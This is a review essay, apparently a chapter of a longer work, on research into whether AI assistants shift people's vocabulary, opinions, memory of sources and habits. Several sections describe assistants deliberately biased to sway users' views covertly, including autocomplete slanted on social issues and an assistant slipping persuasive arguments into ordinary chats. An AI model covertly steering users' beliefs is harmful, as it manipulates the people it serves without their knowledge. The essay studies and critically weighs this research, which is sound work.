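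### Chatbot words in the news

The evidence from news is broader but weaker. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, took up to 100,000 pre-ChatGPT news sentences in each language, cut them in half and had a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complete them. He then compared the model's endings with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the words most overrepresented in the model's endings in 24 of the 34 languages.

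Juzek next looked in real news for the 20 words the model overused most in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while that of comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, fell by 4.5%. Changes in the overused words ranged from a rise of 88.9% in Romanian to a fall of 33.2% in Persian.

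Three things could produce this pattern even if no journalist changed her vocabulary. News sites may have published text that a chatbot wrote. The mix of sites in the collection changed from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for it. Some of the words were already slowly becoming more common before 2022, although their use grew faster afterwards. He describes the findings as correlational and adds that they don't show that languages are becoming more similar overall.

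The falls are also hard to interpret. Korean fell 22.2%, but Juzek's news data stop in 2024. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) follows academic abstracts up to August 2026 and finds that AI-associated vocabulary grew in the later years. The growth may have started late in Korean, though abstracts and news are different kinds of writing.

### Do people talk like customer-service bots?

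In a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, Selcen Ozturkcan, Inci Toral-Manson and Jean-Paul Peronard coined the term "robotoid humanness" for a gradual drift towards whatever a machine handles best. The paper is theoretical, as Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026) makes clear. Tangermann (2026) notes, despite the title *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic*, that nobody has yet tested its framework in the real world. Even so, headlines about the paper in August 2026 announced that customer-service AI was making people behave like robots. The University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* said that the research "has found" effects on how consumers see themselves.

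In the proposed mechanism, which is close to Lanier's, a service bot forms a distorted picture of the customer from statistics, and the customer gradually adapts to that picture. Toral-Manson sees early signs of this in people who change how they speak to voice assistants or write job applications for screening software. However, like the people in Lanier's credit-rating example, they are generally aware that they are adapting. In her third example, writers avoid certain words so that nobody mistakes them for a chatbot, which is the opposite of adopting an AI system's words.

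Branigan and colleagues' work makes it quite plausible that people simplify their speech for a bot, but whether they keep doing so after the call is unknown and worth testing. The paper proposes experiments to measure whether people become clearer, more consistent and more predictable over repeated conversations. To test for a lasting effect, the experiments would also need to record participants talking to other people.

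### Borrowed words and borrowed beliefs

Picking up a word such as "mug" from a chatbot does not in itself change a person's opinions. The same is true of "delve", "meticulous" and "emphasize", which people can use to argue for any conclusion.

Pickering and Garrod's theory gives some reason to expect more than this, since it holds that shared words help to produce a shared view of the situation. People also behave as though adopting a word means accepting an opinion. Opponents in the abortion debate, for example, refuse to use each other's terms, "fetus" and "unborn child". But shared words do not always produce a shared view. In a 1993 study by Garrod and Aileen Clark, children playing together used the same word, such as "square", to mean different things, and misunderstood each other as a result.

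Topics are closer to beliefs than single words are, because someone who writes an essay about addiction has at least been thinking about it. Bhat and colleagues compare the assistant to a newspaper, which may influence what its readers think about much more than what they think. Two writers in their study took up a topic from the assistant in order to argue against it. They look heavily influenced if we count topics, even though they rejected the suggested opinion.

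Another writer said the suggestions "kinda convinced me that the cons are more". This sounds like a change of belief, and experiments that measure opinions after co-writing have found such changes. But the writer said this only minutes after finishing the essay, while the assistant's sentences were replaying on the screen.

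## When a suggestion becomes the user's own opinion

The writer who said that an assistant's suggestions "kinda convinced me" may have changed their mind permanently or only until the interview ended. The second premise, internalisation, requires that the change last and that the writer regard the new opinion as their own.

The psychologist Herbert Kelman drew the classic distinction between lasting and superficial influence in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958). Someone who complies says what another person wants to hear, and stops when nobody is watching. Someone who identifies with another person adopts a view because of the relationship, as a teenager may adopt an older brother's politics, and keeps it while the relationship matters. Someone who internalises a view accepts it because it fits what she already believes and values, so she keeps it after its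 source is gone.

Whether a person's opinion changed and whether the person is wrong about where it came from are also separate questions that need separate tests. A student can change her mind after a lecture and correctly credit the lecturer. A man who sincerely believes that he invented his colleague's slogan is wrong about its origin, but he may not agree with what it says.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

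*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment whose logs Bhat and colleagues later searched for topics. In it, 1,506 Americans answered a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that favoured social media, some with one that opposed it, and some with none. Human judges rated a sample of the full sentences the assistants suggested and found that 86% supported the intended side.

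People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The gap was widest among people who finished quickly, so some of them were probably accepting whatever the assistant suggested. But it remained among those who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post.

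Opinions changed less than the essays did, so people seem to have written quite a lot that they did not endorse a few minutes later. In a survey after the essay, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Across the full range of answers, the favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, while the essays shifted by about 0.5.

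Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the essay, because people who have just stated a view tend to stick to it. The assistants were randomly assigned, so the groups' earlier opinions should have been about the same. Yet the assistants shifted even these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some participants had apparently revised their memory of what they used to think, which would make a new opinion feel like an old one. Alternatively, they may just have wanted to look consistent.

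Most people did not think the assistant had affected them. Of those whose own view it supported, 34% said that it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those it contradicted. Many of the people who denied this must be wrong about their essays, which changed a lot, but they could easily be right about their opinions. A rise from 35% to 45% needs only one person in ten to change their answer, so the other nine can truthfully say that they didn't.

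### Five more topics, and a list of the same arguments

Much of the same team then ran two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, and published them in *Science Advances* in March as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). Dolan (2026) describes both designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

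In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without help. Everyone then took a survey that mixed a question about testing with questions on unrelated subjects.

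According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who wrote with AI autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone, on a scale from 1 ("no") through 3 ("not sure") to 5 ("yes"). A half-point shift is equivalent to every second person moving one step. A list of arguments had a weaker effect.

About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. This comparison is less reliable than the others because these people chose to refuse the suggestions and may have differed from the control group to begin with. However, that difference probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. In the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who refused everything in this one probably already leaned against the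 AI's position.

The second experiment supplied the missing baseline by recording its 1,097 participants' opinions weeks before they wrote, so it didn't rely on their memory of earlier views. Each then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4's suggestions leaned left or right depending on the topic. When one participant began an answer on the death penalty with "In my view", the software suggested continuing that it should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Opinions moved from their baseline towards the AI's side, while the control group's opinions did not change.

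Again, most participants noticed nothing wrong. Science News reports that about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

The researchers expected a warning to help, since warnings have had some success against misinformation. They told some participants about the assistant's bias before they started writing and others right after they finished. Neither warning reduced the shift, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*). The study spread 1,097 people over four topics and several groups, so it could have missed a small benefit, but not a large one.

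The result contrasts with the history of "delve", which many speakers seem to have dropped once they learned that it was associated with chatbots. A speaker can notice herself saying "delve" and choose another word, but working out which part of her opinion on fracking came from a suggestion is much harder. Being told about the bias may therefore leave her with nothing definite to correct. After the warning that followed the writing task, people knew that the assistant was slanted but their opinions stayed shifted, which also shows why the two questions need separate tests.

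### Why writing something might make people believe it

Part of the effect may be ordinary learning, since good arguments change minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes experiments in which people became more supportive of a policy after reading a single AI-written message, without writing anything themselves. But learning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the list of arguments didn't work as well as the autocomplete.

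The comparison is imperfect, however, because people saw the list before they began and may have skimmed it, whereas the suggestions kept appearing mid-sentence, where the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study found them hard to ignore. Williams-Ceci and colleagues themselves became more careful on this point. In their preprint's abstract, they said that the assistant influenced people partly by leading them to put biased viewpoints into their own writing. In the published abstract, quoted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, they draw only the safer conclusion that easier access to the biased information doesn't fully explain the effect.

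Jakesch and colleagues also argued that participants had not learned from the assistant, because they expected persuasion to build up gradually and the essays were slanted from the first sentence. This is weak evidence, since anyone who accepts a slanted suggestion for her first sentence will start with a slanted sentence, whether or not she has learned anything.

An AI system can also influence people without giving them any arguments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer on about 33% of trials when the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3% when it agreed, and their judgements moved towards the AI's bias. But the mood of 12 faces is hard to judge, so it is reasonable to take a second opinion, and the result may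 not apply to opinions on questions such as whether the death penalty should be legal.

The act of writing may also change people's opinions. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people without a firm opinion work out what they think partly from what they have said and done. The woman in the opening example would see that her email mentions the effect on small shops and conclude that she cares about it. If this is right, the shift should be largest in people with weak opinions and in those who accept the most suggested text. Jakesch and colleagues did find more influence on people who accepted suggestions often. But people who already agreed with the assistant also accepted more suggestions, so prior agreement could explain the pattern too.

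Cognitive dissonance theory predicts instead that the shift will be largest where the text clashes with what the writer thought before, because people feel uncomfortable when their words conflict with their beliefs and adjust the beliefs to fit. A third possibility, biased scanning, is that writing on one side of a question brings that side's arguments to mind, so the writer recalls them more easily when the survey begins. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the study's lead author, told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to distinguish between these three explanations.

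Self-perception and dissonance do not easily explain the shift in opinion among people who accepted no suggestions, since they had not written the AI's words. Biased scanning explains it better, because they could have kept thinking about an argument they refused to type. But reading the suggestions may also have made their own sentences more one-sided, in which case all three explanations remain possible.

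Self-perception works only if people accept the text as a fair record of what they think, and they seem very willing to do so. In the main study in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. For each proposal, they then received an AI-written version and were told to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They made changes only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI's paragraph for explaining their view to someone in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

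For some versions, the AI received only a number from 0 to 100 showing how strongly the writer agreed, so it had to supply every reason itself. Writers still preferred the AI's paragraph more than half the time.

Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted rated the writers of those paragraphs as 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale. Writers had said that they didn't want to seem more extreme. If people do infer their views from text they have approved, they should drift towards these slightly stronger opinions. But Röttger and colleagues studied how readers saw the writers, so their results don't show whether any writer's opinions changed.

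Another theory about writing concerns its audience. In 1978, Tory Higgins and William Rholes found that people who described a man to someone who liked him made the description kinder, and afterwards came to like him more themselves. They called this "saying is believing". The theory fits emails to a boss rather well, but it fits the co-writing experiments less well, because people with and without an assistant were writing for the same imagined readers. It could explain the difference between the two groups only if people were trying to please the assistant, and Jakesch and colleagues found little sign of that in their participants' comments.

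### Forgetting whose idea it was

People may also forget that a suggestion came from software, though none of these explanations depends on that. Psychologists were studying this kind of forgetting long before AI assistants existed. In the source-monitoring framework, which Marcia Johnson and colleagues developed, memories aren't labeled with their source, so people infer it from clues such as how vivid the memory is, where they were at the time, and whether they remember the effort of thinking the idea up. When the clues are poor, they go by how familiar or easy the idea feels.

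People sometimes mistake someone else's idea for their own, which is called unconscious plagiarism. In 1989, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had people take turns naming members of a category, such as sports, and some of them later gave other people's answers as their own. Autocomplete seems likely to cause the same mistake, because its suggestions appear in the writer's own document, in fluent prose, halfway through a sentence she has begun.

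In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested how well people remember which ideas came from a chatbot. Each of the 184 participants produced 40 short ideas for solving practical problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence explaining each one. They had to take half of the ideas and half of the sentences from a chatbot. For example, one participant took the phrase "Resilient Infrastructure" from the chatbot and then explained in their own words that tough buildings and roads can withstand floods and storms.

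About a week later, the participants saw the sentences again, mixed with new ones. For each one they remembered, they said whether the idea and the sentence had been their own work or made with AI. The table shows how accurately they identified the source of the ideas.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Average confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85.2 |
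| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 78.9 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 80.0 |

The last row matters most for the second premise. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so poor memory alone doesn't explain the 37.7% accuracy. When people had explained a chatbot's idea in their own words, they usually claimed the idea as their own too. They were about as confident as in the other two rows involving a chatbot, and those who felt surest of an answer were slightly less likely to be right.

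Vanity doesn't explain this, because people also credited the chatbot with about a third of their own ideas when it had written the sentence. They seem to have judged whose idea it was by the sentence, which was all they had in front of them. Many said afterwards that they had gone by the writing style. Someone rereading her sent emails would also have little but the wording to go by.

The worrying row also describes the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study who reworked the assistant's points to make them their own. Reworking a point may be the surest way to forget that it came from the assistant. Bhat and colleagues raise another concern: people tend to find arguments more convincing when they have worked them out or elaborated on them themselves.

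Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, found even worse memory for who had written a text when people had only read it. They showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements, each on a mock page from one of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written content. In a surprise test, people recognised most of the statements. But when they had forgotten which website a statement came from, they showed no detectable memory that an AI had written the AI statements, and only a little that a human had written the others. They could hardly remember the individual websites either, so this isn't evidence that AI text is special. The researchers had asked them to imagine preparing for a pub quiz, which gave them little reason to care who supplied the answers.

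Neither study involved people's convictions. A person can forget that "Resilient Infrastructure" came from a chatbot without caring about infrastructure. So these errors can explain why a suggested opinion might feel like a person's own, but not why anyone would hold it. If source confusion caused the shift in opinions, reminding people of the source should weaken it. The warnings in the *Science Advances* study were close to such a reminder, but they didn't reduce the shift. Source confusion therefore probably isn't the main cause, at least within an hour of writing, when most people can still remember that they had an assistant.

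### Defending an answer they never gave

Petter Johansson and Lars Hall study a more extreme mistake, which they call choice blindness, in which people defend choices they didn't make. During a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, gave voters a survey on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They then used sleight of hand to alter the answers, putting each voter in the opposite camp, and asked the voters to explain their positions. The voters detected no more than 22% of the altered answers. For many of the others, they did what the woman defending small shops did and found reasons for a view that somebody else had supplied.

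The altered answers can also change what people remember saying. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers altered people's answers in the same way and later asked them to recall their original answers. When people had missed the change, 68% of the recalled answers had moved in its direction. Of the answers the researchers had not altered, people recalled only 19% differently. People probably miss changes most often on questions where they have no firm view, and they would answer those less consistently anyway, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

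Voting intentions are harder to change than memories. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the procedure in Argentina and, unlike the Swedish team, found no change in how people intended to vote. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, as if they sensed something was wrong. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to the other side's candidate, "at least momentarily". Its explanation is close to Bem's, that people inferred their views from the answers they had apparently given.

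In these experiments, Hall and colleagues lied to people about what they had chosen, whereas a writer who accepts an autocomplete suggestion has chosen it. ChatGPT's memory is closer to the experiments, because an entry such as "User likes Nirvana" can record a preference that the person never expressed. Choice blindness suggests that some people who read such an entry would agree with it and give reasons for the preference. Researchers could easily test this by planting a few false entries, with permission to deceive participants until the study ends.

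### Whether the new opinions last

The co-writing experiments asked for opinions soon after the essay, so they can't show internalisation in Kelman's sense. Dolan reports that the *Science Advances* experiments measured only short-term effects, and that it is unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or months. The study had a baseline from opinions people gave weeks earlier, but it didn't ask for their opinions again weeks afterwards.

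Participants' desire to tell the researchers what they seemed to want to hear probably explains little of the shift in opinions. Only about 14% of Jakesch and colleagues' participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, and the later experiments hid the opinion question among others. The wish to be consistent is harder to rule out. Someone who has just written five sentences against social media may call it harmful in a survey two minutes later because saying anything else would feel odd, and then think no more about it.

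Most evidence that brief encounters with AI can have lasting effects comes from open conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot encouraged people to judge certain behaviour more leniently. Their average rating of how immoral it was fell from 7.49 before the conversation to 7.10 just after it, and to 6.97 at a later follow-up. However, the finding is based on 47 people, and the follow-up result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). The chatbot was also arguing for a position rather than suggesting phrases to someone trying to write.

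By contrast, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an assistant slipped arguments about universal basic income into people's ordinary chats, with little effect on their views. But people had little exposure to these arguments. The assistant raised the subject in only 11% of the conversations that gave it an opening, and each person had about 18 such conversations, so each saw roughly two mentions in eight weeks.

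No email program is known to slant its suggestions against fracking. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. That would require a widely used assistant with a consistent bias and a shift in opinion that lasted until election day, which nobody has shown.

But the second premise could hold even if suggestions did not push all users the same way. The woman's mail program was not set up to favour any view about high streets, and it might have suggested disabled parking to her neighbour. If both of them adopted the concern they were offered, one might turn against the plan and the other might support it if it included more parking bays, leaving the average opinion on their street unchanged. The co-writing experiments would miss this kind of influence because they push many people the same way and compare averages. To find it, researchers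 would have to pick each person's first suggestion at random from several reasonable ones, then ask them a month later what worried them about the plan.

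## What repetition does: habituation, habit and familiarity

In most of the co-writing experiments, each person had a single session with an assistant. Someone who uses Gmail or ChatGPT every working day has hundreds of sessions a year, and the third premise is that their small effects accumulate.

*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) describes how repeated conversations with a chatbot might narrow a user's thinking. A user asks questions that fit what she already believes, and the chatbot adapts its answers to her. With each conversation she considers fewer alternatives and grows more confident, although she has learned nothing new. Each change is too small for her to notice. The researchers offer this as a conjecture for others to test.

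A common explanation for such drift is that people get used to suggestions and stop questioning them. Over a century of psychological research on how people and animals get used to things only partly supports this.

### Getting used to a suggestion

Habituation is the technical term for a drop in a behavioural response that comes from repeating the stimulus and not from tired senses or muscles. This paraphrases the standard definition from 2009, quoted in *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain research.

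Even plants habituate. Mimosa, the "sensitive plant", folds its leaflets when something touches it, but after enough touches it reopens them and stops folding. *Habituation as optimal filtering* suggests that it stops because folding protects the leaflets but interferes with photosynthesis, so the plant does better if it ignores harmless touches, such as rain.

Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer drew up the classic list of habituation's features in 1966. When Rankin and colleagues, in *Habituation revisited*, updated the list in 2009, they made substantial changes to only a few of the features and added one on long-term habituation. Three features matter most here:

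- The response falls to a certain level and then stays there.
- It recovers at least partly if the stimulus stops for a while, which is called spontaneous recovery. According to *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, the response may fall faster after several rounds of repetition and recovery.
- A strong new stimulus can bring the old response back at once. This is dishabituation, which *Learning in Plants* includes among the features of habituation. A tired muscle wouldn't revive just because something new had happened, so dishabituation helps to show that the animal has learned something.

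Whether repetition makes AI suggestions more or less influential depends on which response weakens. Suppose the woman with the mail program sees twenty suggestions a day. At first she reads each one and checks whether it matches what she means. If she starts checking them less, she'll soon press Tab without thinking, as one of Bhat and colleagues' writers did within a single essay, and the suggestions will influence her more. They will influence her less if she starts noticing them less and types past the grey text, as people scroll past adverts.

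*Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) describes habituation as learning to ignore irrelevant stimuli, which fits the second outcome better. However, people have less reason to ignore a suggestion that saves them work. Someone using a mail program may therefore check its suggestions less if they are usually good, and notice them less if they are usually bad.

A company could find out from its own logs. After a two-week holiday, the weakened response should have partly recovered. The woman should then accept fewer suggestions than before she left if she had stopped checking them, or more if she had stopped noticing them. An absurd suggestion, such as "love and kisses" in an email to her boss, should also make her check the next few more carefully. Dissegna and colleagues explain that habituation can be specific to one context, so she might still check carefully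 in a program she has just installed.

### Liking, believing, doing and trusting

Repetition has at least four other effects that people confuse with habituation, and they have different consequences for the third premise.

Mere exposure makes people like things more. In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers up to 25 times each. The more often people had seen something, the more favourably they rated it. In a later review of more than 200 experiments, the correlation between exposure and liking was about 0.26, so exposure explained roughly 7% of the differences in liking. Very frequent exposure can bore people and reverse the effect. An assistant that keeps offering the phrase "a thriving high street" might make the woman fonder of it without giving her any new belief about shops.

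The illusory truth effect does concern belief. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to judge how likely various plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. The students rated the statements that appeared in every session as increasingly likely to be true. Across many such experiments, repetition raises belief by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Most of the gain comes from the first repetition, and each further one adds less. The effect could lead the woman to believe a claim such as "most shoppers arrive by car" if her assistant repeated it, but it applies to statements of fact, and much of what people care about isn't factual.

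Habits concern actions. Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked 96 volunteers to choose something to do every day after the same cue, such as drinking a glass of water after breakfast, and to report over 12 weeks how automatic it felt. The feeling of automaticity grew most with the early repetitions and then levelled off. Among the people whose reports fitted this curve well, the median time to get close to the maximum was 66 days, with individual estimates ranging from 18 to 254 days. Pressing Tab during a pause has what a habit needs: a regular cue, an easy action and an immediate reward. Carr's prediction that writing one's own replies would come to feel like a lot of work is also about habit. A person can be in the habit of accepting suggestions and still disagree with many of the sentences she accepts.

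Complacency is a failure to check a machine that usually works. In a 1993 flight simulation, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people became much worse at catching its failures after about 20 minutes. They caught about a third of the failures, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone doesn't eliminate it. It depends on how reliable the machine seems, so people may check an AI system less if it makes fewer mistakes.

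The effect of repetition levels off with habituation, habits and illusory truth, and can reverse with mere exposure. This counts against the idea that one suggestion, repeated for years, keeps moving a person further. But an assistant can make new arguments for the same view. If it has a saved note that the woman cares about small shops, it can bring up rents one week, parking the next and delivery vans after that. Her response to each argument could level off while her overall opinion kept moving.

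### Three hundred rounds with a biased AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides the clearest evidence that an AI system's influence can grow with repetition. In the face experiment, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, with each set visible for half a second. Exactly half of the sets were sadder than average, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an AI on these answers, and its output was "more sad" 65% of the time.

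The AI probably exaggerated the bias for the same reason that an agent picks drama every night. When the answers in its training data are inconsistent, leaning towards the more common one improves its score. To test this, Glickman and Sharot trained the AI on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". It then answered "more sad" every time.

Another 50 people judged 150 sets alone and then 300 with the AI. They always gave their own answer before seeing the AI's answer to the same set, so they couldn't copy it. Working alone, they said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. The researchers also ran versions that replaced the AI's answers with other people's, and versions in which they lied to participants about where the answers came from.

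| Who gave the other answers | Who participants thought it was | "More sad", first 50 rounds | "More sad", last 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The AI's stronger bias and the label "AI" both contributed to the drift. Practice alone can't explain it, because people who worked without the AI became less biased as they went on.

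The drift may also stop once people's answers match their partner's. The AI answered "more sad" 65% of the time, and by the last 50 rounds people had moved about three-quarters of the way from their original rate to that figure. The human answers were "more sad" only about 55% of the time, and people who thought these answers came from an AI ended up at almost exactly that rate. Both results are consistent with such a limit, though 300 rounds are too few to be sure.

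It was also quite reasonable to learn from the AI. Nobody told the participants the right answers, and a computer's repeated disagreement in one direction is some evidence of a mistake. In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. An accurate algorithm made their estimates more accurate. One that overestimated by about 25 points made them overestimate too, by about 5 points on average over five blocks of trials, and the error grew by about a point per block. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally.

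Influence can therefore build up within an hour, though the effect on opinions is probably smaller than on judgements of faces.

Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the drift lasts. In a third experiment, people chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, then looked at AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, and chose again just after the pictures disappeared. They chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards.

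### Wrong answers to seven puzzles

Repetition could also teach people to hand questions over to AI. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no checking. They contrast this with offloading, in which a person gives a tool one defined step, such as a sum, and stays in charge of the rest.

They tested it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such puzzles. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

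People consulted the chatbot about half the time. When they did and it was wrong, they followed it in 79.8% of cases. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably by giving the same tempting answer in most cases, so many of those who followed the chatbot would have made the mistake anyway. Overall accuracy, a fairer measure, was 45.8% without a chatbot, 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

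Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by 11.7 percentage points, and those who received more wrong answers were not detectably less confident. But nobody in this experiment told them which answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave gave another group feedback after each puzzle and paid them for right answers. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% without feedback or payment. This kind of complacency can therefore be reduced, although even this group followed the wrong advice more often than not. Because they received both feedback and payment, it isn't clear which of the two helped.

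Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the research as showing that AI is now a third mode of thought, as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation. Seven puzzles in one sitting can't show that, or whether surrender becomes more common with use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) interprets a decline in how much mathematics students retain as surrender "operating at population scale". It argues that calculators and search engines caused no such decline, because they left the reasoning to the student. Even if this is right, it concerns lost learning, not opinions.

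### After people stop using ChatGPT

If repeated suggestions change how people think, some of the change should remain when the suggestions stop. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this with 61 students. Every day for a week, the students listed unusual uses for an object, such as a brick, and worked on a product problem, such as new functions for virtual reality glasses. Half of them used ChatGPT from day 2 to day 6. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on days 1 and 7, and again on day 30, when they listed uses for a sponge.

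While the students had ChatGPT, they produced more ideas that judges rated as novel and useful. This advantage largely disappeared on day 7. Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run", but their ratings don't show this, because the students fell back to about the level of the control group, not below it.

The similarity results are more worrying. The table shows how alike the answers to the unusual-uses task were within each group, measured by the average cosine similarity between their embeddings.

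| Day | Control group | ChatGPT group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nobody used ChatGPT) | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.48 | +0.09 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.48 | +0.16 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.59 | +0.11 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.53 | +0.15 |
| 7 (nobody used ChatGPT) | 0.33 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| 30 (nobody used ChatGPT) | 0.33 | 0.39 | +0.06 |

The difference appeared as soon as students began using ChatGPT and stopped growing after the second day of use. About three-quarters of it vanished the day after they stopped. Some of it seems to have remained a month later, when it was a little under half its average size during use. This is the most direct evidence that similarity can outlast use of the tool, but it is limited.

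Oddly, the difference was larger after a month than after a day. Similarly, a second measure, of how widely the answers spread out on a map of meanings, showed no narrowing in the ChatGPT group on day 7 but a clear narrowing on day 30. A lasting change in how people think should be visible on both days, so the sponge may partly explain the day-30 result. The 465 pairs also come from only 31 people, each of whom appears in 30 pairs, so a few students with similar ideas can raise the whole average. However, a third measure, which counts shared strings of characters, stayed higher in the ChatGPT group on both days.

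In De Rooij and Biskjaer's review of 19 studies, people's answers remained more alike in later tasks, though only a few of the studies tested this (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). The reviewers compare this lasting similarity to fixation, in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of anything else. A single good example can cause fixation, so this carry-over would support the claim that AI influence lasts but not that it accumulates.

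*Your Brain on ChatGPT* is much more famous but much less informative. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each person kept the same condition for three sessions, and 18 returned for a fourth in which the ChatGPT and no-tools groups swapped. In an IBM article, Kosmyna said that people who started with ChatGPT and then wrote alone had lower "neural engagement" than those who did the reverse.

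With 18 people split between two groups, one or two unusual participants could produce such a difference. In a comment on the study, Stanković and Doetsch (2026) raise concerns about the small sample and reproducibility, and argue for a more conservative reading of some findings. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reports scientists' warnings against reading too much into the study. The people who switched away from ChatGPT were also writing without tools for the first time in the experiment, while the no-tools group had already practised three times. The switchers' lower engagement might reflect inexperience with the task rather than any lasting effect of ChatGPT. Brain activity also doesn't show whether anyone's opinions changed.

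TIME reported that the ChatGPT users put less effort into each successive essay, and that many were copying and pasting by the end. This bears more directly on the third premise, because habit or complacency would produce such a decline. However, the users may also have been getting bored with writing essays for researchers. And someone who pastes in an essay without reading it properly is unlikely to absorb its opinions.

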